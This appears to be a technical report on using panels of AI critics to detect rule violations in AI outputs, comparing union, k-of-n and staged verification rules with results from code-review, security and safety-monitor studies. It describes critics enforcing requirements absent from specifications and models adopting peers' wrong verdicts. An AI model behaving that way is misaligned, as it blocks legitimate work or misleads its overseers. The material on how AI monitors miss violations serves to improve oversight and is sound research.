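| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8 | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | 4 | 32.7% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
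| Terra, Haiku and Astra pooled | 20 | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| Terra with one added instruction | 8 | 60.9% | 36.7% |

With four readings each, Astra flagged 11.5 percentage points more of the faulty programs than Terra, at about the same false-alarm rate. Astra's four readings also did at least as well as Terra's eight, though the difference in detection is well within the margin of error. A reading at high reasoning probably costs more, so the two weren't compared at quite equal cost.

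The last two rows are stronger evidence against simply adding critics. Dong added an instruction to Terra's rulebook to look for what the visible tests don't cover. Eight readings by Terra alone then flagged more faulty programs than twenty readings by three models, with almost the same share of false alarms. Dong didn't test that difference directly, and the instruction suits programs that have already passed their visible tests. Still, a developer should probably improve the instructions before paying for more critics.

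Sonnet's low score shows that a more capable model isn't automatically a better critic. Sonnet is larger than Haiku but flagged far fewer programs, because it rated few of the problems it reported as serious enough to block a program. If any reported problem counts as a flag, however minor, Sonnet flagged 59.1% of the faulty programs and 34.0% of the correct ones.

Kumar and colleagues also found that Sonnet reported fewer problems than Haiku. On an outside benchmark of 50 real code changes, Haiku found 41.2% of the known problems and Sonnet found 22.1%, at similar precision. In the team's own tests, Haiku cost less than a third as much per review as Sonnet.

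Results from other comparisons vary. In Song's test, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the mixed pair's advantage over two Claude sessions may therefore have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer.

Zeng and colleagues found that five merged reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash scored slightly higher than one review by the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, 20.5 against 19.4 on a measure that combines detection and precision. The five also cost about a third less. But a single review by GPT-5 found 35.9% of the points, which is more than ten merged Flash reviews found, though its precision was slightly lower.

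In Yang and colleagues' security test, most of the gain came from switching to a newer critic, and keeping the old one as well added little. GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found. A developer who used both would catch only those four more flaws than with GPT-6 Sol alone, a gain of 1.5 percentage points. The new model's reviews were also slightly cheaper.

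Giving the same model a more thorough procedure helped too. With Anthropic's security-review software, Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.5% of the flaws in the 260 changes it finished, compared with 73.8% in a direct review. It found six flaws that all eight models had missed in direct reviews. The median cost was about ten times as high, and the reports explaining those six flaws each listed 14 to 32 findings, which someone would have to sort through.

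## What do extra critics cost in false alarms?

Each added critic is also another chance to flag a clean output by mistake. If every critic flags clean outputs at rate *f*, and the critics' false alarms are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* critics flags a given clean output is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

The combined false-alarm rate follows the detection formula, with *f* in place of *p*. At *f* = 5%, two critics together flag 10% of clean outputs, five flag 23% and ten flag 40%. As long as *f* is small, false alarms grow almost in proportion to the number of critics, while each added critic improves detection by less than the one before.

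### Five critics on 10,000 replies

Suppose 2% of the shop's replies contain a forbidden refund promise, and each critic has *p* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.05. Out of 10,000 replies, 200 contain a violation and 9,800 are clean. The table compares one critic with five independent ones under three rules:

| Rule for flagging a reply | Violations caught | False alarms | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
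| One critic | 100 | 490 | 50% | 17% |
| Any of five (union rule) | 194 | 2,217 | 97% | 8% |
| At least two of five | 163 | 221 | 81% | 42% |
| At least three of five | 100 | 11 | 50% | 90% |

The union rule catches nearly twice as many violations as a single critic, but it raises more than four times as many false alarms. About one in twelve of its flags would be a real violation, compared with one in six for a single critic.

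When violations are rare, a rise in false alarms can sharply reduce precision, the share of flags that are correct. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble that raised false alarms 9.4 times as often. If 1% of images were AI-generated, the single detector's precision would be 57% and the ensemble's 13%.

### Requiring a second flag

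The last two rows of the table are examples of a *k*-of-*n* rule, which flags an output if at least *k* of *n* critics do. With independent critics, its detection rate is

Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* critics from *n*. Replacing *p* with *f* gives the false-alarm rate.

The two-of-five rule catches 63 more violations than a single critic and raises 269 fewer false alarms. A reply with a violation gets 2.5 flags on average and a clean one only 0.25, so requiring a second flag removes far more false alarms than detections.

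Real critics gain less from this. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models judge AI-written comments on students' programs, of which about 7.5% were invalid. Most of the models caught fewer than a quarter of the invalid comments. The table treats an invalid comment as the violation. The union figures are approximate because some verdicts were missing, and the precision is calculated from the two rates:

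| Rule | Invalid comments flagged | Valid comments flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 4 of 14 | 30.9% | 4.5% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 53.5% | 16.2% | 21% |
| Any of 14 (union rule) | 71–74% | up to 42% | about 12% |

A simple majority caught only 19.2%. Jain and colleagues preferred the four-vote rule because it best estimated how many comments were valid overall. A developer who wants to stop invalid comments might choose another rule, since the four-vote rule lets more than two-thirds of them through.

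A *k*-of-*n* rule also needs a way to decide whether two flags concern the same violation. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) tested panels of AI judges that looked for faulty steps in written reasoning. When a majority had to name exactly the same step, the panels found only 38% to 63% of the faults, though their precision was 86% to 93%. If the shop instead accepts any two flags on the same reply, critic A's correct complaint about the refund and critic C's mistaken one about the return address would count as agreement.

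### One critic with a lower bar

Comparing the union's 97% detection rate with a single critic's 50% is unfair, because the union also flags far more clean replies. The shop could tell its one critic to flag anything slightly doubtful, which would raise both its detection rate and its false-alarm rate. A critic that flagged everything would catch every violation. A fair comparison would use systems with the same false-alarm rate.

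Suppose a critic gives each reply a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold, and that the scores of clean replies and of violations follow two bell curves of equal width. If a single critic with *p* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.05 lowers its threshold until it flags 22.6% of clean replies, as the five-critic union does, its detection rate rises from 50% to 81%. The union detects 97%. On these assumptions, about two-thirds of the union's apparent gain comes from flagging more readily, and the remaining 16 percentage points come from having more critics.

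The shop could also adjust all five critics' thresholds so that the panel as a whole flags 5% of clean replies:

| Rule | Each critic's false-alarm rate | Each critic's detection rate | Panel's detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critic | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Any of five | 1.0% | 25% | 76% |
| At least two of five | 7.6% | 59% | 90% |
| At least three of five | 18.9% | 78% | 92% |

All three panels beat the single critic, but the union rule does worst of the three. It stays within the false-alarm limit only if each critic is very strict, whereas a majority rule can use lenient critics because their false alarms rarely coincide. The ranking could change with other score distributions, and correlation between the critics reduces the gains.

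The gain from adding critics can disappear with real monitors. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested all 21 pairs of seven safety monitors under the union rule. No pair beat the best single monitor at the same 1% false-alarm rate.

### How much worse is a miss?

The best rule also depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm. In the shop's case, moving from the two-of-five rule to the union rule catches about 31 more violations and adds 1,996 false alarms, or 64 for each extra violation. The union rule is the better choice if one miss does more harm than 64 false alarms. Moving from three of five to two of five adds only 3.4 false alarms per extra violation.

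In general, if exactly *j* of *n* independent critics flag an output, the odds that it contains a violation are

[π / (1 − π)] × (*p*/*f*)ʲ × [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *f*)]ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where π is the share of outputs with a violation. It pays to hold the output back when these odds exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss.

The formula also applies to replies that no critic flags. About one in 1,200 of those still contains a violation. If a miss is more than about 1,200 times as bad as a false alarm, the shop should have a person check every reply, whatever the critics find. So with these five critics, the union rule is best when a miss is between 64 and 1,200 times as bad as a false alarm. If violations were ten times rarer, the lower limit would rise to about 650.

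### When false alarms overlap

Like misses, false alarms can be correlated, and when they are, the union rule flags fewer clean replies. Five critics that each flag 5% of clean replies could together flag anywhere from 5%, if they all flag the same ones, to 25%, if they never overlap.

Suppose all five critics flag the same 4% of clean replies, perhaps because those replies mention a refund that the policy allows. Each critic also flags about 1% of the other clean replies independently. Each critic's false-alarm rate is still 5%, but the union's is 8.9% instead of 22.6%. If the critics still caught 97% of violations, precision would be 18%, slightly better than a single critic's.

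The same overlap weakens rules that require several flags. The two-of-five rule would flag 4.1% of clean replies instead of 2.3%, because a second critic often repeats the first one's mistake.

Critics that share false alarms probably share misses too, in which case the union rule adds fewer false alarms than it would with independent critics, but also catches fewer extra violations. Li and Hai found that models' errors were about as correlated on good items as on bad ones.

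### Critics that reject too much

Some AI critics already detect nearly all violations but raise many false alarms. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of modules written in Verilog, a language for designing digital circuits. One module in each pair was correct and the other contained a bug. Each model saw the specification and one module at a time, and had to judge the module without running it.

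Across 12 models, the reviewers rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. Eleven models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but the share of correct modules they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. Some misapplied Verilog's rules, and others enforced requirements that weren't in the specification.

The choice of critics matters because a panel under the union rule raises at least as many false alarms as any of its members. Claude Haiku 5.5 missed four bugs and rejected two correct modules, while GPT-4.1 rejected 67 correct modules. Adding GPT-4.1 to Haiku could catch at most four more bugs but would reject at least 65 more correct modules.

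Asking the same model several times didn't improve accuracy, because a majority vote can't remove a false alarm that the model repeats every time. Mahmud drew five answers per module from each of three models, with some randomness, and each model's five answers all agreed on 93% to 94% of the modules. Taking the majority lowered accuracy by 0 to 1.3 percentage points. When Mahmud chose three models from different companies without using the test items, their majority vote did no better than the best single model.

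Changing the prompt helped the weaker reviewers much more. Asking GPT-4.1 to trace the circuit step by step and give its reasons before its verdict raised its accuracy from 70% to 86%, mostly by reducing false alarms. Asking for the same tracing after the verdict didn't help.

Some AI critics flag too little rather than too much, as the judges in Jain and colleagues' study and the verifiers in *TeamBench* did. A developer therefore has to measure both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate on the task at hand before deciding whether to add critics.

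### Flagging the repaired code too

A group of critics can have a high detection rate and still completely fail to tell good outputs from bad. *MultiVer* (Rajan, 2026) combined four AI agents that checked code for security, correctness, performance and style. The system flagged a sample if the security or correctness agent raised a warning. The test set contained 100 Python samples with real vulnerabilities and 102 repaired ones.

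The system caught 82.7% of the vulnerable samples, averaged over three runs, and flagged 85.0% of the repaired ones. Its precision was 48.8%. Flagging every sample would have caught all the vulnerabilities with a precision of 49.5%, so the flags did not help distinguish vulnerable code from repaired code.

Rajan emphasises that the security agent alone caught 65.7%, which makes the full system look 17 points better. But Rajan reports no false-alarm rate for that agent, so the gain may come entirely from flagging more code. A weighted vote didn't solve the problem either, since it caught 37.7% of the vulnerable samples and flagged 35.3% of the repaired ones.

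Rajan argues that the false alarms are acceptable because a missed vulnerability can lead to a breach, while a false alarm takes only an engineer's time. That is a good reason to tolerate false alarms in general, but this system flagged about 84% of the samples, and reviewing the other 16% as well would catch every vulnerability that a reviewer can recognise. The test was hard, however, because a repair may differ from the vulnerable code by a single validation check, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary code could be much lower.

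As with Dong's scientific reports, some apparent false alarms may be real problems missing from the test's labels. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) studied AI judges that checked answers against source passages. The test counted an answer as clean if it did not contain a particular planted error. When people reviewed 25 of the judges' apparent false alarms, they found that the judge had correctly identified some other error in 22 of them, and that none was clearly a false alarm.

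### Unanimous juries

Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested a form of the union rule that accepts an output only if every critic approves it. Six open-weight models wrote and judged 492 database queries for an online shop. The researchers ran the queries on ten test databases to determine which were correct, then evaluated every possible jury of one to six models.

Ullah and Serwadda call accepting a wrong query a false positive, which is a miss in this report's terms. They score each jury by the share of correct queries it accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts. This equals *p* − *f*, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate.

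The best single judges scored just under 0.4, and some judges accepted more than 60% of the wrong queries. The best juries of two or three scored only slightly higher. Juries of four or five accepted few wrong queries but also rejected more correct ones. At every size, juries that included weaker models tended to score worse. Five of the six models had written correct queries for almost every request, so the results on wrong queries are based on relatively few cases.

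### Checking flags before anyone acts on them

The main way to limit false alarms is to separate finding violations from confirming them. Several critics flag anything suspicious under the union rule, and a second stage checks each flag before anyone acts on it. This multiplies the panel's detection rate by the share of true flags that the second stage upholds, and its false-alarm rate by the share of false flags that it upholds.

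*Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) points out that, in software security, a two-stage system can't detect more than its first stage does. The second stage reviews only what the critics flag, which is a reason to make them flag generously.

Evidence on how well a second stage can work comes from the technology company Tencent. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, used 433 warnings from a program that scans code for bugs. Tencent's staff had judged 328 of them false and 105 real. The researchers had four language models check the warnings using several methods:

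| Second-stage check | False alarms removed | Real bugs wrongly dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 26–52% | 16–38% |
| Model also reads the surrounding code | 84–96% | 14–35% |
| Model checks whether the program could reach the fault | 94–98% | 12–25% |

The most thorough method cost at most 12 cents per warning, while Tencent's staff spent 10 to 20 minutes on each one. But even this method dismissed at least one in eight real bugs.

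In the shop's example, the results depend heavily on the quality of the second-stage check. Under the union rule, five critics flag 2,411 of the 10,000 replies. With Claude Opus 4, the thorough method removed 94% of false alarms and dismissed 12% of real bugs. If the second stage performed as well on these replies, the system would catch 171 violations with 133 false alarms, better on both counts than the two-of-five rule. If it performed only as well as the same model did with a plain prompt, the system would catch 161 violations with about 1,640 false alarms, worse on both counts than the two-of-five rule.

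Tencent's results may be too optimistic for flags raised by AI critics. A scanning program often warns about faults that could never occur, and a language model can recognise many of these false alarms by reading more of the code. But an AI critic's false alarm comes with a plausible argument, which another language model may accept.

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* tested a filter on AI reviewers' rejections. When a reviewer rejected a program and proposed a fix, the filter ran both versions and overturned the rejection if they behaved identically or if the fix failed where the original worked. This reversed 62 of 195 false rejections of Python programs, lowering the false-alarm rate from 12.5% to 8.6%. But it also reversed 11 correct rejections, raising the share of faulty programs accepted from 0.8% to 1.2%.

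A second check can also change many verdicts without improving the result. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), an AI judge flagged facts that seemed to be missing from clinical notes, and a second stage searched each note for a quotation containing the flagged fact. The second stage overturned 79 of 299 flags and accounted for about a third of the cost per note, but it had no measurable effect on how well the system told complete notes from incomplete ones.

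Checking only the flags that critics call serious would save money, but severity labels only weakly separate correct findings from false alarms. When a different model reviewed the work in Song's test, it labelled 70.0% of its correct findings and 54.7% of its false alarms as major or critical.

Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, made the second stage adversarial. AI agents tried to disprove each suspected flaw in widely used software, and the flaws they couldn't disprove went on to practical tests and a critic from another model family. These stages dismissed about 135 of 171 suspected flaws.

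Agreement among the agents could mislead in either direction. Ten reviewers all confirmed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, but a simple test showed that it didn't exist. Agarwal then made practical testing a required stage. In another case, the agents unanimously dismissed a real flaw in the colour-management library lcms2 because triggering it seemed to require at least 174 MB of data. A human overrode them, and an agent with a different assignment found a way to trigger the flaw with 4.8 KB. Agarwal didn't measure how many of the other dismissed candidates were real.

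## How can critics be made to miss different violations?

Two critics complement each other when the violations that are hard for one are easier for the other. A developer can try running the same model again, changing its instructions, using another maker's model, supplying different evidence, or adding a check by ordinary code or by a person. In tests so far, rerunning a model has made the least difference and combining a model with code the most.

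### Running the same model again

A language model generates text partly at random, so a second run can reason differently and catch a violation the first run missed. But if detecting a violation requires something the model never learned, every run will probably miss it.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes how alike such runs can be, even when the agents are free to do almost anything. In one experiment, 30 agents running on the same model set out to build a computer game together, and 18 of them gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another, researchers asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, and more than half built either a ray tracer, which renders realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more because they will have different histories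 and information.

Extra runs can also add more false alarms than detections. Dong tested this on SciCode, a set of research problems split into programming steps, with tests written by scientists. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra read 81 faulty programs and 150 correct ones without seeing any tests. One reading flagged 61.7% of the faulty programs and 19.8% of the correct ones. At least one of eight readings flagged 72.8% of the faulty programs and 36.0% of the correct ones. The seven extra readings added 11 percentage points to the detection rate and 16 to the false-alarm rate. Eight independent readings would have caught over 99.9% of the faulty programs.

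### Changing the instructions

A new instruction can make a critic check something it would otherwise skip. Telling Terra to look for what the visible tests don't cover roughly doubled its detection rate over eight readings, as described earlier. In a related test with one reading per program, Dong found that the same instruction raised the number of faulty programs flagged from 10 to 25 out of 56. Haiku, which had written the programs, then revised them once using the critiques. The instruction raised the share that passed the hidden tests by only 5.4 percentage points, which could be chance.

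Sometimes a new prompt mainly changes how readily a critic flags anything. In the SciCode test, Dong first gave Terra the whole research problem as the task, although each program was meant to solve only one step. Over eight readings, Terra flagged 87.7% of the faulty programs and 68.7% of the correct ones, sometimes because a single step didn't solve the whole problem. With a second prompt that named the step as the task, the figures for the same programs were 72.8% and 36.0%.

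A developer who saw only the detection rates would prefer the first prompt, even though it wrongly flagged about two-thirds of the correct programs. To find out whether two prompts make a model miss different violations, the developer has to compare which violations each prompt catches at similar false-alarm rates.

### Four specialists

Another option is to give each critic a different type of fault to look for. Rajan (2025), in *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory*, built a verifier from four agents, one each for correctness, security, performance and style. The later MultiVer system used the same four specialisms. Rajan's agents were ordinary programs that analysed the code's structure and searched for known patterns.

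Rajan claimed that using several agents improved accuracy by 39.7 percentage points. That is the difference between all four agents together (72.4%) and the average single agent (32.8%) on 29 code samples. But the correctness agent alone scored 75.9%, so the full system did slightly worse than its best single agent.

The published results for all 15 combinations of agents show where the gain came from:

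| Number of agents | Average accuracy, all combinations | Combinations with the correctness agent | Combinations without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.8% | 75.9% | 18.4% |
| 2 | 47.7% | 74.7% | 20.7% |
| 3 | 61.2% | 73.6% | 24.1% |
| 4 | 72.4% | 72.4% | – |

Average accuracy across all combinations rises with the number of agents because larger combinations are more likely to include the correctness agent. It is one of the four single agents, and it appears in half of the pairs, three-quarters of the triples and the full system. Among combinations that include it, average accuracy falls slightly as agents are added.

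The sample was also too small and lopsided to support a strong conclusion. The correctness agent judged only one more sample correctly than the full system did, 22 against 21. The published rates imply that 24 of the 29 samples were faulty, so flagging every sample would have been right 24 times, more often than any of the 15 combinations.

In a larger test with 99 samples, the full system caught 76.1% of the faulty code but also flagged half of the correct code. Its accuracy was 68.7%, while flagging every sample would have scored 71.7%. Rajan argued that many of the false alarms were reasonable for a company with strict standards. For example, 43% of them concerned missing error handling, which is not necessarily a bug.

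### What the verifier's theorem assumes

Rajan supported the design with a theorem. If more than one agent is informative and every pair is conditionally independent, several agents together carry more information about whether code is faulty than any one of them does. Under a second theorem, each added agent contributes less new information than the one before.

Pairwise independence is enough for the first theorem, as long as no single agent already gives a perfect answer, but it isn't enough for the second. Suppose three critics read a mix of faulty and correct programs. Either exactly one critic or all three flag each faulty program, and either none or exactly two flag each correct one. All the possible patterns of flags are equally common.

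Each critic then flags half of the faulty programs and half of the correct ones, so its verdict alone gives no information about whether a program is faulty. Any two verdicts together give none either, because all four combinations of flags are equally likely whether the program is faulty or not. With all three verdicts, however, anyone can identify every faulty program by checking whether the number of flags is odd. Although every pair of critics is conditionally independent, all the information arrives with the third critic, which is the opposite of diminishing returns. Ruling out such cases requires all the critics to be jointly conditionally independent, not just pairwise.

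This example is contrived. A more practical weakness of the theorem is that it concerns the information in the agents' outputs, which a poor decision rule can waste. In the test with 29 samples, the correctness agent caught 19 of the 24 faulty ones alone, but 17 when combined with the security agent. Rajan's system combined weighted scores with thresholds. Under the union rule, adding an agent couldn't have reduced the number caught.

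Rajan's evidence for independence is also indirect. The correlations between the agents' scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.25, but Rajan measured them on faulty and correct code mixed together and acknowledged that they don't establish conditional independence. A low correlation also doesn't make an agent useful. On their own, the performance and style agents flagged none of the 24 faulty samples.

### Using models from other makers

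The usual way to get critics with different training is to use models from different makers. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) compared this with changing the prompt. The Amazon researchers needed to check labels for 12,726 synthetic product descriptions. Each label said whether a claim about the product was correct, incorrect or impossible to tell from the text. For example, if a laptop stand's description mentions its silver finish but not its weight, the claim that it is black is incorrect, and any claim about its weight is impossible to check.

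The researchers created 21 judges by giving three different prompts to each of seven models, all from different makers. The average error correlation was 0.53 between judges that used the same model with different prompts, and 0.34 between judges that used models from different makers.

To see what this means for two critics, suppose that each judge is wrong on 12% of items, which was the average. Two prompts for one model would then both be wrong on 7.0% of items, and two makers' models on 5.0%. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on 1.4%. Changing the maker therefore removes more than a quarter of the joint errors that remain after changing the prompt, but still leaves far more than independence would. (These correlations cover every kind of wrong label, so they may differ from the correlations for missed violations alone.)

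Scarinci and colleagues also compared panels of different sizes by majority vote:

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 1 | 88.0% |
| One model, three prompts | 3 | 89.9% |
| Three models, same prompt | 3 | 91.8% |
| Seven models, same prompt | 7 | 93.2% |
| Seven models, three prompts each | 21 | 95.2% |

A panel of three judges gained about twice as much from using three different models as from using three different prompts. Once all seven models were on the panel, new prompts still helped, but adding 14 more judges gained only two points. By the usual formula, the 21 judges are equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes.

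The best single judge scored 92.1%, three points below the full panel. However, this comparison favours the panel. For 89% of the products, the researchers accepted the original label as correct because the panel's majority agreed with it, without asking a person. The panel was therefore automatically scored as correct on those products, and any judge that disagreed with the majority was scored as wrong.

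Kohli found that using judges from different families barely helped, which seems to contradict the Amazon result. The results most likely differ because "same family" meant different things in the two studies. Amazon's same-family judges were a single model with different prompts, while those in Kohli's panel of nine were different models from one maker, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Kohli's comparison is also imprecise, because only two of the panel's 36 pairs were from the same family.

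The studies' results are much closer for models from different makers. Amazon's correlation between makers is 0.34, and the averages across Kohli's whole panel, in which nearly all pairs were models from different makers, are 0.33 to 0.39 on three datasets. Together, the results suggest that using a different model helps more than rewording the prompt, but they don't show whether the second model has to come from another maker.

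Even models from seven makers shared some weaknesses in the Amazon study. They tended to confirm a claim when the text mentioned something close to it. One claim was that a wall clock had no alarm. The text didn't mention an alarm, so the right label was "impossible to tell", but the majority called the claim correct. Another description mentioned a cart's wheels but not its caster type, and the panel still confirmed a claim about the type. Critics from several makers could make a similar mistake with the shop's replies, for instance by approving a refund promise because the policy mentions refunds.

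Adding another maker's model also did little in Dong's SciCode test. With the second prompt, Terra's eight readings missed 22 of the 81 faulty programs. Eight readings by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 caught only three of those 22, about half as many as would be expected if the two models' misses were independent. The comparison may understate what another maker's model can add, because Haiku had written the programs and ran with almost no randomness.

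### Different models trained by one teacher

Models with different names may have learned from the same source. In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). If the teacher misses a violation, its students are likely to miss it too.

Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026), in *Augur*, prove a result about this for majority votes. Suppose the teacher is right with probability *p*_T. Each student copies the teacher's answer with probability φ, and otherwise answers correctly with probability *p*₀, independently of the other students. As φ approaches 1, the accuracy of a majority vote among any fixed number *n* of students approaches *p*_T, because all *n* students copy the teacher with probability φⁿ, and their vote is then right exactly when the teacher is.

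In this model, adding students doesn't help a majority vote even when the copying is imperfect. If φ is above one half, most students in a large panel will agree with the teacher on nearly every question, so the panel's accuracy again approaches *p*_T.

The union rule does somewhat better because one student that departs from the teacher can be enough. If *p*_T and *p*₀ are now the chances of catching a violation, the chance that all *n* students miss it is

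(1 − *p*_T)[1 − (1 − φ)*p*₀]ⁿ + *p*_T[(1 − φ)(1 − *p*₀)]ⁿ.

The first term covers violations that the teacher misses, and the second covers those it catches. Suppose the teacher catches 80% of violations, students copy it 90% of the time, and they catch half of violations when they don't copy it. The table compares these students with independent critics that have the same detection rate:

| Number of critics | Students of one teacher | Independent critics |
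|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 77% |
| 5 | 84.5% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 88.0% | over 99.99% |

Five students catch only slightly more than their teacher does alone. Even this calculation may overstate the gain, since it assumes that students who depart from the teacher do so independently, but they may also share a base model or training data.

Khedar and colleagues' experiments offer limited evidence on how to make critics miss different violations. Their system at PayPal predicts how people will react to a product or policy change and recommends whether to ship, revise, delay, segment or mitigate it. Over successive rounds of distillation, a model's agreement with its teacher rose from one to seven out of ten archived cases. Its accuracy on 50 real decisions barely changed, so it was mainly learning to imitate the teacher. A second version, trained further on preferences, got exactly the same decisions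 right and wrong as the first. But that version was built directly on the first, and the researchers didn't test a panel of separately distilled models.

One team advises developers never to distil a critic from the model that produced the training targets, and to use an unmodified model from another family instead. Using a critic from another family doesn't by itself make a system accurate. One version of the team's full system, which used Claude models to write its reports and GPT-5.2 as the critic, chose the right action 14% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The other stages differed too, so the result doesn't show that the critic was at fault.

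### Giving critics different evidence

A critic can't reliably catch a violation without the evidence that reveals it. If the shop's critics see only the policy and the assistant's reply, none of them can tell that the headphones arrived six weeks ago, so they will all tend to miss the forbidden refund promise, even if the critics come from different companies. Giving one critic the delivery record lets it detect this violation.

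Dong cites Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), who found that an AI auditor detected methodological pitfalls in research done by AI systems far better when it could read the logs and code than when it had only the finished paper.

Dong's study of reported scientific results shows how checks that use different evidence can catch errors the others miss. Each item contained a program, a log of its output, a results file and a written report. In 49 of the 74 faulty items, these documents contradicted each other. In the other 25, described earlier, the same wrong value appeared everywhere, and it was either a thousand times too large or off by 5%.

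A program traced every number in each report back to its source. It flagged all 49 inconsistent items and none of the 25 consistent fabrications, because it could only compare the documents with each other. The AI auditor flagged 23 of the 25, usually by reading the code and working out what the result should be. In one case, it calculated that a measure of the difference between two probability distributions should equal 1, while every document gave 1,000.

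The two checks together flagged at least 72 of the 74 faulty items, which is close to the ideal case of critics with opposite weaknesses. But the auditor's prompt included the program's findings, so we can't tell from this test how many of the 49 inconsistencies the auditor would have found alone.

Dong also had a program run the code again and compare its output with the report. This provides evidence that reading and tracing cannot, but the program missed four faults in which the correct value was close to zero, because the faults changed it by less than the default tolerance for rounding errors.

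### Letting code check what it can

Ordinary programs and language models miss violations for different reasons. A program doesn't lose track of a long table, but it catches only the violations its author anticipated. A model can notice problems that nobody wrote a rule for, but it may overlook a fault that a simple rule would always catch.

Dong measured how well the two combine on tables of scientific data. The test used 280 extracts of 120 rows each, with a card that explained every column and its unit. Half of the extracts were clean, and each of the others had one of seven faults, such as mixed units, duplicated rows or swapped columns. Dong wrote a validation program from the documentation and fixed it before creating any of the extracts. Terra read each extract four times:

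| Check | Faulty extracts flagged (of 140) | Clean extracts flagged (of 140) |
|---|---|---|
| Validation program | 92 | 0 |
| Terra | 65 | 4 |
| Either | 112 | 4 |

If the two checks' misses had been independent, together they would have flagged about 114 of the faulty extracts, almost exactly the number they did flag. The correlation between their misses was only about 0.07. In the clinical test described earlier, the misses of the rule-based program and the AI judges were also close to independent.

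The overall correlation is low, but the results differed greatly between types of fault. The program did better than Terra on every fault it was designed to catch. Terra contributed mainly by finding mixed units and swapped columns that the program had missed, which required comparing the meaning of different columns. In one extract where a value had been converted to a different unit, Terra pointed out that three atoms whose radii spanned 135 picometres couldn't have an average radius of 1.6 picometres.

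Both checks missed 28 faulty extracts. Terra flagged none of the 20 with shuffled values in the target column and none of the 20 with duplicated rows. Detecting those faults requires comparing many rows, which a program usually does better. If the errors in real data were mostly of these kinds, Terra would add very little.

Adding the program produced no extra false alarms, whereas adding some AI models would have produced many. Haiku flagged 67 of the 140 clean extracts. In at least 48 of them, it made a claim that the file plainly contradicted, such as the wrong number of rows. Dong's four tables were small and the faults were artificial, so other data could give quite different rates.

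A developer can divide the work of checking the shop's rules in the same way. A language model is better than a program at recognising that "we'll put the full amount back on your card" is a refund promise. Once the model has identified the promise, a program can compare the delivery date with the 30-day limit without error.

### Adding people

People learn about the world differently from language models, so they may notice different things. Kohli's finding that people share mistakes less often than AI models do also held on two more datasets, where ten people were worth 4.8 and 4.0 independent votes and nine AI judges were worth at most 2.5. These figures compare people only with other people, so they don't show how often a person catches what AI critics miss.

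The Amazon study comes closer to answering that. An expert reviewed all 1,416 products on which most of the 21 judges contradicted the original label. The published totals imply that the expert agreed with the majority on 786 of them, with the original label on 470 and with neither on 160. The AI majority was therefore wrong in 44% of these disputes, so human review is valuable for them.

Human review added much less when the panel agreed with the original label. Scarinci and colleagues had an expert check 400 such products. The expert overturned 12, and at least one judge had dissented in each case. A second expert, who couldn't see the panel's verdicts, would have overturned five. Neither expert overturned any of the 100 unanimous verdicts, but 100 is too few to rule out an error rate of around 3%.

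The union rule misses a violation only when every critic passes it, and these violations are the hardest to justify sending to a person. The Amazon results suggest that unanimous mistakes are rare when a short text states the answer fairly clearly. They were much more common in Kohli's test on how sentences relate to each other, where about 9% of unanimous verdicts were wrong.

### Why critics should answer separately first

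Critics with different weaknesses can lose the benefit of those differences by reading each other's verdicts, even if they all reason well. Suppose half of all replies contain a violation, and each critic's private judgement is right 70% of the time. The critics report in turn and can see the earlier verdicts. Each reports the verdict that is most likely given all the evidence, and follows its own judgement if the evidence is balanced.

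If the third critic can see that the first two passed a reply, it should pass the reply too, even if its own check suggests a violation, since two judgements outweigh one. It would have passed the reply whatever its check found, so its verdict gives the fourth critic no new information, and the fourth faces the same choice. No later critic will flag the reply either, a pattern economists call an information cascade.

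The first two critics together miss 9% of violations, and under the union rule the miss rate stays at 9% however many critics join the queue. Ten critics who answered separately would together miss fewer than one violation in 100,000, but they would also flag 97% of clean replies, compared with 51% for the ten in sequence. On both measures, the ten in sequence do no better or worse than two separate critics, so the shop would pay for eight who contribute nothing.

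Language models don't weigh evidence this carefully. Some, like GPT-5.4 in Shehata and Li's test, readily adopt a wrong answer when simulated peers agree on it.

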